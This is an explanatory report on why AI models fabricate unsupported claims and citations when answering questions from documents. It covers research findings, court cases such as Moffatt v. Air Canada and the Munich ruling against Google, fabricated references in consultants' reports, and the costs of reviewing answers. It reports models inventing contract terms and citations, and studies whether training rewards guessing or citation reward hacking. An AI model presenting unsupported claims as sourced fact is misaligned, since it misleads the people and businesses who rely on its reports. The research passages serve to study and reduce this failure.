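Sometimes the file never reaches the model. Nobody uploaded it, or it is a scan without searchable text, or the assistant has access to its title but not its text. A quick check is to copy an unusual sentence from the original and search the index for it. If the search finds nothing, the file needs to be uploaded or run through character recognition before any other repair is worth trying.

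A model can find the right document, fail to open it, and describe its contents anyway. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, and requires them to cite sources. Outside coding, a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. On research questions, web search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 51.6% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models describing PDFs that they had found but couldn't open directly from the links.

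When the file is in the index but the search misses the passage, a better search helps. Ru and colleagues replaced BM25 with a vector search, which raised claim recall, the share of reference claims found in the retrieved passages, from 74.0% to 83.5%. Hallucinated claims fell from 8.7% to 5.7% for GPT-4 and from 5.1% to 3.3% for Llama 3 70B. Retrieving more passages is an even easier change. Going from five passages to 20 raised claim recall from 61.5% to 77.6% and the share of claims that the passages supported from 88.1% to 92.2%. Noise also rose slightly, from 34.0% to 35.4% of claims.

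A search can also return only part of a clause. If the passage leaves out "by registered post", the statement about email is unsupported rather than contradicted. An evaluator can detect this quickly with Test 2, because the answer should improve when they paste in the full clause. In the same study, doubling the passage length from 150 to 300 tokens raised claim recall from 70.3% to 77.6%. Adding overlap between passages barely changed recall, which went from 77.8% to 78.1%.

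Those averages come mostly from general questions, where one lost sentence seldom reverses the answer, though it often does in a contract. Splitting contracts at clause boundaries, so that a rule and its exception stay together, therefore probably helps a legal department by more than those averages.

### Incomplete and conflicting evidence

The passages may be on the right topic and still not settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a model can do it while the assistant is in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult examples for sufficiency.

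Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop came from having evidence, since the models also answered more questions correctly. But when the evidence was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer, perhaps because text on the right topic made the question seem answerable. The models are all from 2024.

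Blocking every answer whose context is insufficient also discards correct answers. The leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was poor. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Blocking every answer with insufficient context makes more sense for private contracts, because a model can only guess at a term it hasn't been shown.

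Instructing a model to abstain takes fewer resources. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 questions. The instruction brought the hallucination rate of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to 0%, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Fifty questions are too few to establish that the true rate is zero.

Neither approach would reliably catch the exit fee. The employee asked how to end the contract, and the passages contain enough to answer that. The fee was an extra claim in an otherwise well-supported answer, so a sufficiency check has to cover each claim as well as the question.

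Old and new versions of a document can contradict each other. Joren and colleagues count contradictory evidence as insufficient unless the context also shows which version applies. The supplier amendment shows this by referring to the master agreement and changing its notice period. If the context contains two undated copies of a travel policy with different limits, the assistant can't tell which applies, so it should report both limits and decline to choose. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instruction to abstain was less effective on questions with conflicting evidence, and the model still made mistakes on them.

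The definition also doesn't account for missing amendments. It treats the old master agreement as sufficient on its own, because "90 days" is a plausible answer given that text. No check on the passages can reveal that an amendment is missing, so the company has to manage versions in the index by removing superseded files, recording which agreement each amendment changes, and retrieving the two together.

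### False premises and repeated mistakes

The question "How much is the exit fee?" assumes that there is one. To test whether that assumption contributed to an unsupported answer, the evaluator can ask "Does the contract impose an exit fee?" instead. If the new answer no longer includes a fee, the original wording was at least partly responsible. Questions that make such assumptions were often the hardest in the Luxembourg legal study.

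In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, probably because an obscure item appears somewhere in the training text, which makes a model more likely to guess. If this carries over to company documents, an assistant will probably handle a question about a nonexistent supplier better than one about a plausible but nonexistent fee from a real supplier. One possible fix is to have the assistant search for evidence of a question's premise before answering, and say so when it finds none.

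In a conversation, the false premise may come from the assistant itself. If it mentions an exit fee that isn't in the contract, the next prompt includes both that claim and the contract. HalluHard studies this with conversations that each start with one of 950 questions and continue with two natural follow-ups written by another model. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine.

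Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation (20%), while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Repetition may not explain the whole rise in the hallucination rate, because follow-up questions also tend to ask for finer detail, which is harder to get right. In coding, where later questions narrowed to fixing one function, the rate fell.

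The evaluator can test whether an earlier mistake caused the unsupported answer by asking the last question in a new conversation. If the new answer is supported, the assistant should search the documents again at every turn and treat only them as evidence, not its own earlier replies.

### When memory overrides the text

Suppose the amendment is in the prompt and the model answers "30 days", a figure that appears in none of the passages. Adding evidence won't help, because the prompt already contains it. If the model also answers "30 days" when asked without the documents, it is probably relying on what it learned in training.

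ReDeEP, a detection method that Sun and colleagues published in 2024, traces unsupported answers to an imbalance inside the model. The components that copy material from the prompt contribute too little, and the layers that store learned knowledge contribute too much.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds another possibility. Its method works backward through the network from each piece of an answer to calculate how much each earlier piece of text contributed to it. Hallucinated pieces depended less on the supplied documents and more on what the model had just written. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model treating a factual phrase like connecting text, which only has to read smoothly. The exit fee fits this description well.

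This evidence is only suggestive, because Hu and colleagues tested answers from small, old Llama models, and a weak link to the documents could accompany a hallucination without causing it. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a proprietary model can't use it and has to rely on the tests above.

One fix is to make the model copy out its evidence before it writes an answer. Kabra and colleagues tried this at Bloomberg on about 500 questions from their pilot. A Llama model extracts passages word for word, and ordinary software compares them with the retrieved documents in runs of five words. The software keeps a passage if more than 70% of the runs match. Otherwise it trims the passage, corrects its link or discards it. In a second request, the model answers from the remaining passages.

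| Method | Answers with a link to a page the search had not returned, 8B model | Same, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with citations | 31% | 18% |
| Prompt that requires a citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% |
| Extract, check, then answer | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are partly a result of the design, and they apply only to links, not to claims. But answers also more often cited a document that experts had chosen, with the share rising from 52% to 77% for the small model and from 73% to 93% for the large one. The middle row shows a risk of demanding more citations, which gave the smaller model many more chances to invent them.

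### Do training and testing reward guessing?

None of this explains why a model supplies missing information when it could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in 2025, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. The explanation has two parts.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a newly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The terms of a private contract are an extreme case, since they don't appear in the training text at all.

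The second part concerns what happens afterwards. Developers try to train these errors away, but they choose between models using tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, guessing pays only when

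q − L(1 − q) > 0, or q > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three, the threshold is 75%.

The next test used 4,326 factual questions and gave the models no documents. As a simple precaution, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows scores without and with this precaution.

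| Model | Accuracy, no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Developers would reject the precaution for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it if they penalized errors. Kalai and colleagues emphasize stating the penalty in the prompt, but much of the improvement comes from the penalty itself, since the precaution also raised all four scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without stating it in the prompt.

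The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage caution, but nobody retrained a model to test whether different scores would produce better ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Joren and colleagues had less success training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, as those models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

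Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that a language model must always produce a next token and has no internal way to check whether what it writes is true. On this view, "I don't know" is just another pattern of text, and only an outside system that checks claims against verified facts can stop hallucination. They report that their version of such a system, the Licensing Oracle, prevented every false answer in their experiments.

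They are right that a model can't learn from any reward what a missing amendment provides. But their stronger claim, that a model has no basis for knowing when to abstain, doesn't fit the evidence. The models in Fan and colleagues' experiment declined to answer about invented items more often than about obscure real ones, so they must have had some basis for doing so. The Licensing Oracle also needs a structured store of verified facts, and a company that had one for all its contracts would have much less need for an assistant that reads them.

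The most direct test of the incentive account gave a mixed result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the trained assistants but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups.

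The rise is what one would expect if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that it would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The assistants may instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to cite sources they didn't have. Naboulsi's verdict on the training explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

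A company can't change how a vendor trains its model, but it can state the stakes in its prompt, for example by saying that a wrong contract term is far worse than no answer. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, but they were still badly overconfident. When each error lost three or nine points and the double-answer precaution wasn't used, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

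## What happens when a business acts on an unsupported answer

An unsupported answer does little harm until someone relies on it, and employees have good reason to rely on an assistant that answers from the company's own files. The answer names a real supplier, often links to a real document and appears in a tool that the company provides. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) similarly argues that an invented policy carries the same authority with customers as a real one when it comes from a firm's own support channel. The employee also asked the assistant to avoid reading the supplier agreement, the one step that would expose the error.

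### The cost of the email and the exit fee

Suppose the supplier charges $10,000 a month. The employee emails the notice on March 1, expects the contract to end 60 days later, on April 30, and hires a replacement starting May 1. When the payments stop, the supplier points out that the agreement requires notice by registered post. The employee then sends a registered letter, which arrives on May 15, so the contract runs until July 14. The company pays two suppliers for about two and a half months, at an extra cost of roughly $25,000. A court might accept an email that the supplier had clearly read, depending on the contract and the governing law, but arguing the point would cost money.

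The harm from the invented exit fee is harder to notice. If a new supplier would save $1,000 a month, a fee of $20,000 would take 20 months to recover, so the manager may decide to stay. The company then misses out on $1,000 in savings every month, and it receives no invoice or letter that would expose the mistake. Or the employee might use the termination letter to offer to pay the fee. The supplier has every reason to accept, and the company may then owe money that the contract never required.

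Employees also copy false claims into other records. The employee might enter the fee in the contract register, the spreadsheet where the company tracks its costs and renewal dates, and the finance department might budget from it. If the assistant searches that register too, the register will support its next answer about the fee, and the strict rule will no longer count the claim as a hallucination, although the fee is still false. The measured hallucination rate would then fall even though the error had spread.

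An assistant can mislead more people than a colleague who misremembers a contract, because it answers everyone and only a few people ask the colleague. In the invented test of the exit fee, the claim appeared in 14 of 20 runs. Automation can spread an error even faster. A program that acted on the claim about email would send forty disputable notices in an afternoon if it contacted forty suppliers whose contracts each had a registered-post clause.

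The company learns of the email mistake because the supplier objects, but nobody outside the company has a reason to question the exit fee. Most public cases are like the email, in that a customer, a journalist or a court noticed something wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often companies lose money through errors like the exit fee.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, its discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

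In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, considered whether the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation and decided the dispute.

| What Moffatt had to prove | The tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a business serving a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's answer conflicted with the policy page |
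| It was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer can't know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms could have protected the airline. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

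The chatbot in the Air Canada case may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone may have typed the wrong rule into a scripted reply. The case still closely resembles document question answering, because the chatbot's answer contradicted the company's own document and the customer relied on that answer.

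This hardly matters for liability, because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Barry Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes the decision as an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools. Its authority is limited, though. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

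### New York City's business chatbot

In fall 2023, New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners check city rules. The news organizations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told businesses that they could take a cut of employees' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to state the minimum wage correctly.

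The city knew of the risk. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," The Markup (2024) reported. After the first news stories, the city improved some answers, appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, although the service's purpose is to tell businesses what the rules are.

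In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down. The $100 million reported in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* is the city's spending on the whole MyCity system, not just the chatbot.

The chatbot did almost the same job as a company's policy assistant. But the reporters compared its answers with the law, not with the text in the model's prompt. Their tests showed that the answers were wrong, but the cause could have been the search, an outdated page or the model itself. The reporters documented the advice and not its effects, so the harm to businesses that followed it is unknown.

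### The Munich ruling against Google

The case closest to document question answering comes from Germany, where a court compared an AI answer with the pages it cited. Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results and summarize web pages. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to companies that run subscription traps.

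According to a detailed account of the written judgment by PPC Land, a marketing news site, none of the linked pages made that connection, and the first one cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher or its parent company. These were unsupported claims with a false citation. The publishers complained to Google on February 2, but a search on February 10 still returned similar text.

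On May 28 the Regional Court in Munich granted most of the injunction the publishers asked for, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because the overview presented the results in its own words and contained claims found in no source. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the claims. The court added that Google could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone, so it evidently thought it reasonable to expect a faithfulness check.

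Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a casual reader may believe a self-contained statement without checking it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every link.

The trade press has overstated the ruling somewhat. The overview carried no warning about its reliability, so the court had no disclaimer to assess, yet Lucas (2026), in *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers*, presents the ruling as proof that disclaimers don't work. Lucas also presents it as the first by any court on who is responsible for a model's errors, but Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists a Hamburg decision from September 2025 about a chatbot's fabrication and a ruling by the higher court in Hamm two weeks before Munich's. A Frankfurt court had also accepted in 2025 that Google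 could be liable for an incorrect overview, but it dismissed that case because the overview was not false.

The law could still change. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google publicly defends its overviews as designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That defence is hard to reconcile with overviews that made claims found in none of the pages they cited.

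In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements produced by AI (Leonard, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). The decision allows the suit to continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

### Invented references in consultants' reports

Several large consulting firms have published reports with references that don't exist. In 2025 Deloitte Australia repaid part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A similar incident followed at Deloitte Canada a month later. According to AB Magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted amended reports in both cases.

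EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026, after an investigation found hallucinations in up to 60% of its references. The report also contained a contradiction that a reader could have found without checking the sources. In the summary, the world's loyalty points were worth over $200 billion and 30% to 50% of them were unused, but on later pages the unused points alone were worth over $200 billion.

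KPMG's case is the best documented. In October 2025 it published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, which described how well-known organizations were using AI. Four of them disputed the report's account in statements to the *Financial Times*: the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss national railways and London's transport authority. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* adds that KPMG removed it from its websites and began an internal investigation.

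GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had examined the report's 45 citations. Enterprise DNA relays its counts: only five pointed accurately to real sources, while 28 had paraphrased titles and invented details attached to sources that do exist. (Enterprise DNA itself gives the report's title as "Rethinking Excellence in the Era of Agent AI", which is a paraphrase of the same kind.)

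It is unclear whether the errors in any of these cases came from document question answering. For KPMG, The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* suggests careless use of AI search as the likely cause. The 28 garbled citations fit that explanation, since a search could have found real pages that the model then described badly. But a model working from memory also produces titles close to real ones, and nobody outside KPMG can tell which happened without the prompts and retrieved pages. Deloitte Australia's amended report disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, but this doesn't establish that the system searched for the references or wrote them.

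The reports do show how errors spread. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns of "secondary hallucinations", which arise when people and AI systems reuse a false claim from a trusted firm. An assistant that retrieved KPMG's report could have repeated the false story about UBS in an answer that was completely faithful to the report and cited it accurately.

### Errors in legal work

Courts now often see invented citations. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a project tracking AI hallucinations in legal cases was finding about five a day, up from two or three a month before the project began a year earlier. Some of that growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. The count also doesn't separate lawyers who used a general chatbot from those whose tool searched a legal database.

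A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Three filings had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

One possible example is from September 2026, when a user asked Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, for a guide to the UK's rules on promoting cryptoassets and received a polished 58-page document. The user reviewed it and found errors about exemptions, criminal liability and who may approve a promotion, some of them on points that could change what a client is legally allowed to do. The evidence is thin. It comes from the user's LinkedIn post, which *The Harvey episode* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) passes on with an analysis written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT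 checked the criticisms against the regulator's handbook and confirmed most of them, but it had only the transcript and not the guide. It could not establish whether the search, an old version of a rule or the model caused the errors.

### Who is liable

In the supplier example, the company bears the loss. The supplier never said that email was acceptable, so the company can't hold it to that claim. If the supplier's own customer assistant had given the answer, the company would be in a much better position, because it could argue, as Moffatt did, that it had reasonably relied on the supplier's statement. A business customer with a signed contract might find that harder to prove than an airline passenger did, because a court may expect it to have read the contract.

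The Munich case rests on a different kind of claim from misrepresentation, which protects the person who relied on a statement. Defamation law and German personality rights protect the person or company the statement describes. If an internal assistant invented a fraud allegation against a supplier and an employee repeated it outside the company, the business could also face a claim from the supplier.

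Vetrugno concludes that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for the system's statements. The narrower and more practical *KI-Chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm ruling as a warning to insurance brokers and other intermediaries, who must answer for what their chatbots tell customers. Both are sensible working assumptions for a company in Germany, although Vetrugno's goes further than rulings that are still open to appeal.

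Professionals have stricter duties than ordinary sellers. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it, whichever tool produced it. Consultants are bound by their contracts with clients, so Deloitte could lose part of a fee even if no one had acted on the false references.

A company may try to recover its loss from the assistant's vendor, but the contract often makes this difficult. Vendors' standard terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and limit damages to about a year's fees. If the company pays $12,000 a year for its assistant, under such a limit it could recover at most $12,000 of the $25,000 it lost over the email, even if it could prove that the vendor was at fault. A company has the most power to negotiate these terms before it signs the contract.

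Private claimants have so far played a larger part in these cases than regulators. The Munich court held that the EU's AI Act only let the publishers complain to the authorities, and it based its injunction on ordinary civil law instead. It still used the Act's definition of a "provider" to explain why Google was responsible. The Hamm case was based on unfair-competition law, which applies to misleading commercial statements whether or not AI wrote them.

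Whether insurance covers mistakes made by a firm's AI is unsettled. The obvious policy to check is errors and omissions cover, which pays claims arising from mistakes in professional services. Amrish Singh, who runs a company that sells AI agents to insurers, told Hinton (2026) in *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* that he believed this cover should include AI mistakes. The example was an airline's automated email that confirmed a passenger on one flight while the airline's app listed another. An employee had declined responsibility because "AI sends those emails", much the same defence that failed for Air Canada.

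Singh's belief doesn't bind insurers, though, and some are moving to exclude generative AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for it in January 2026. A general liability policy with such an exclusion may not cover a chatbot's false statement. A company would be wise to ask its insurer whether its policy covers such statements, and to get the answer in writing before a claim arises.

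### Where the figure of $67.4 billion comes from

The most common estimate of what hallucination costs is $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. Many articles repeat the figure, but the ones cited here all trace back to AllAboutAI, a website about AI tools. Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credits research compiled by the company Four Dots, which credits AllAboutAI. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits research by the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack, but Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, also took the figure from AllAboutAI.

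Spivack calls the $67.4 billion "documented losses" but gives no list of losses, sample of companies or method. Blake (2026), in *AI Hallucinations Surge as Data Quality Falters*, warns that the number comes from a single source that nobody has independently corroborated. But the article's summary, published in October 2026, says that hallucinations "are projected" to cost $112 billion by 2025, even though 2025 had already ended.

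A second popular figure is $14,200 per employee per year. Spivack attributes it to the research firm Forrester and describes it as the cost of dealing with hallucinations. Viviscape connects it to 4.3 hours a week spent checking AI output. That is about 224 hours over 52 weeks, which values the time at roughly $64 an hour. A company pays this cost of checking even when every answer is right.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. At $14,200 per employee, $67.4 billion would pay for checking by only 4.7 million employees and leave nothing for lawsuits, bad decisions or lost customers. Far more people than that use AI at work, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, or they measure different things.

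Claims about behaviour have also changed as sources repeated them. According to Spivack, a Deloitte survey found that 47% of business users had made at least one major decision based on "potentially inaccurate" AI content. Four Dots reports that 47% of executives used "unverified" content for decisions. Roaming Pigs reports that 47% of users made major decisions based on "hallucinated" content. Unverified content may be correct, so the last version is a far more serious claim, and Spivack's wording does not support it.

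Falls in share prices are a poor substitute. Foley's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an overview by a law firm, notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after a chatbot made a mistake in a demonstration. That is more than the supposed worldwide cost for a whole year. But investors were also judging Google's position against its competitors, and a fall in market value is not money the company paid out.

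No credible total exists for what hallucinations cost businesses, but a company doesn't need one. It can record its own incidents, including the hours spent on each, the money paid and how the error was discovered. It would learn more about its own risk from twenty such records than from the $67.4 billion figure.

### Benefits, and the mistakes people make unaided

A list of incidents includes only failures, but surveys can also cover benefits. In a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 73% reported personal benefits from AI, mostly in efficiency, while 56% said they had made mistakes by relying on output they hadn't checked. The headline of Leodex's *KPMG*, which relays these results, describes the mistakes as "costly", but the piece gives no figures for their cost. Both the benefits and the mistakes are self-reported, and the percentages don't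 measure how large either were.

The survey also can't show how many mistakes the same people would have made without AI. That number doesn't seem small, since lawyers scored below the AI tools in the Vals AI test, and students working without AI also handed in hallucinations in the law-student trial.

The Air Canada decision itself contains two addition errors, presumably made by a person. It lists the fares Moffatt paid as $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but gives the total as $1,630.36. The items it lists for the discounted outward flight add up to $464.23, but it gives the total as $474.23. Each error reduced the award by $10, so Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages instead of $650.88.

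People and assistants tend to make different mistakes, however. An employee who skims the master agreement may well miss the 2025 amendment and give 90 days' notice, which costs the company an extra month. But the employee probably won't come away believing in an exit fee that appears nowhere in the contract. Someone who has only skimmed a document also usually knows they skimmed it and can tell a colleague to check, whereas the assistant's invented fee reads exactly like its supported answer about the 60 days.

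A fair comparison would give the same questions and documents to employees with and without the assistant, then measure the time they take and count the errors in their final work. A company could do this in a few days with a sample of real contracts. It might find that the assistant saves hours and prevents missed amendments but adds a few invented terms. The assistant's value would then depend heavily on whether anyone catches those terms before a letter goes out.

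## Checking answers before anyone acts on them

Whether it's worth paying someone to catch an invented term depends on how often such terms appear, how often they matter and what they cost. Suppose the company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 18% of them contain a hallucination. (This has to be the true rate, not a judge model's raw count.) That makes 1,800 bad answers. Most do no harm, because the false detail is trivial or nobody uses it. If a tenth of them matter, 180 answers a month could cause harm, and

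expected loss = answers × hallucination rate × share that matter × average cost of a harmful error

With an average cost of $500, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.18 × 0.1 × $500 = $90,000 a month, or $9 per answer.

Suppose a reviewer who earns $60 an hour takes three minutes to compare an answer with its passages, and catches 80% of the harmful errors. The check costs $3 and prevents an expected loss of $7.20, so it saves money. It would break even if a harmful error cost about $208 on average. That average is the hardest number to estimate, because a few large losses can raise it sharply. One mistake like the supplier email, at $25,000, costs as much as 50 ordinary ones.

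### The same rate in two tasks

Suppose employees use the assistant only to find documents. If it names the wrong file, the employee opens the file, sees the mistake and searches again, which wastes about a minute. At $1 each, 1,800 such errors cost $1,800 a month, so spending $30,000 to review every answer would make no sense.

Employees who use the system to quote contract terms may copy a term into a letter without opening the contract. If half of the errors now matter, and each of those costs $2,000 on average, the same 18% rate produces an expected loss of $1.8 million a month, or $180 per answer.

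The main difference is that an employee who opens a file will see the assistant's error, whereas one who quotes a term from its answer will pass the error on. A company should therefore decide how to check answers based on what people do with them, even when one assistant handles both tasks. For an employee about to end the supplier contract, a 1.8% chance of a $25,000 mistake is an expected loss of $450, so it is worth taking a few minutes to read the termination clause first.

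### How long to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much time a reviewer should spend, with every cost measured in minutes. Let q be the share of answers with an error, κ the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs later if nobody finds it. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each one found saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if

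q > κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find (κ), 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, so the threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. When the share of the assistant's answers that contain a harmful error (q) is above the threshold, the best checking time per answer is κ × ln(q / threshold). If q is 1.8%, a reviewer should spend just under four minutes on each answer and will find about 53% of the harmful errors.

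A sensible reviewer checks less as the assistant improves, so the share of answers that go out with an error stays at 0.85% until the assistant's own error rate falls below that. Until then, a better assistant only saves review time. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy, since halving κ halves the threshold. Showing the reviewer the exact clause may therefore improve accuracy more than switching to a slightly better model. The result is only approximate, because it depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time, and Lijo's simulations with other patterns gave less constant rates.

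A company also needs evidence before it stops checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 answers and find no errors.

### Adding an automatic check

An automatic detector can reduce the number of answers people have to read. For example, it might catch 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
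|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucination | 1,440 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Answers without one | 820 | 7,380 | 8,200 |
| Total | 2,260 | 7,740 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,260 flags, 64% are correct. Among the unflagged answers, 4.7% contain a hallucination, so labeling them "verified" would be a mistake.

The company can have people review the flagged answers or withhold them. The next table assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of harmful errors at $3 per answer. An employee whose answer is withheld spends ten minutes ($10) finding the right one by hand. Totals are rounded.

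| Policy | Cost of reviewing or searching | Harmful errors left | Monthly total at $500 per error | Monthly total at $2,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 180 | $90,000 | $360,000 |
| Review every answer | $30,000 | 36 | $48,000 | $102,000 |
| Review flagged answers | $6,780 | 65 | $39,000 | $136,000 |
| Withhold flagged answers | $22,600 | 36 | $41,000 | $95,000 |

If each error costs $500, reviewing only the flagged answers is cheapest, though withholding them costs almost the same. At $2,000 per error, it is worth reviewing every answer or withholding the flagged ones. Withholding also denies employees 820 sound answers a month, and some employees may stop using the assistant.

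These totals hold only if the detector catches harmful errors as often as trivial ones. If it mostly catches obvious errors and misses plausible but wrong contract terms, both policies that rely on flags will perform worse than the totals suggest.

### How fast and accurate live checks are

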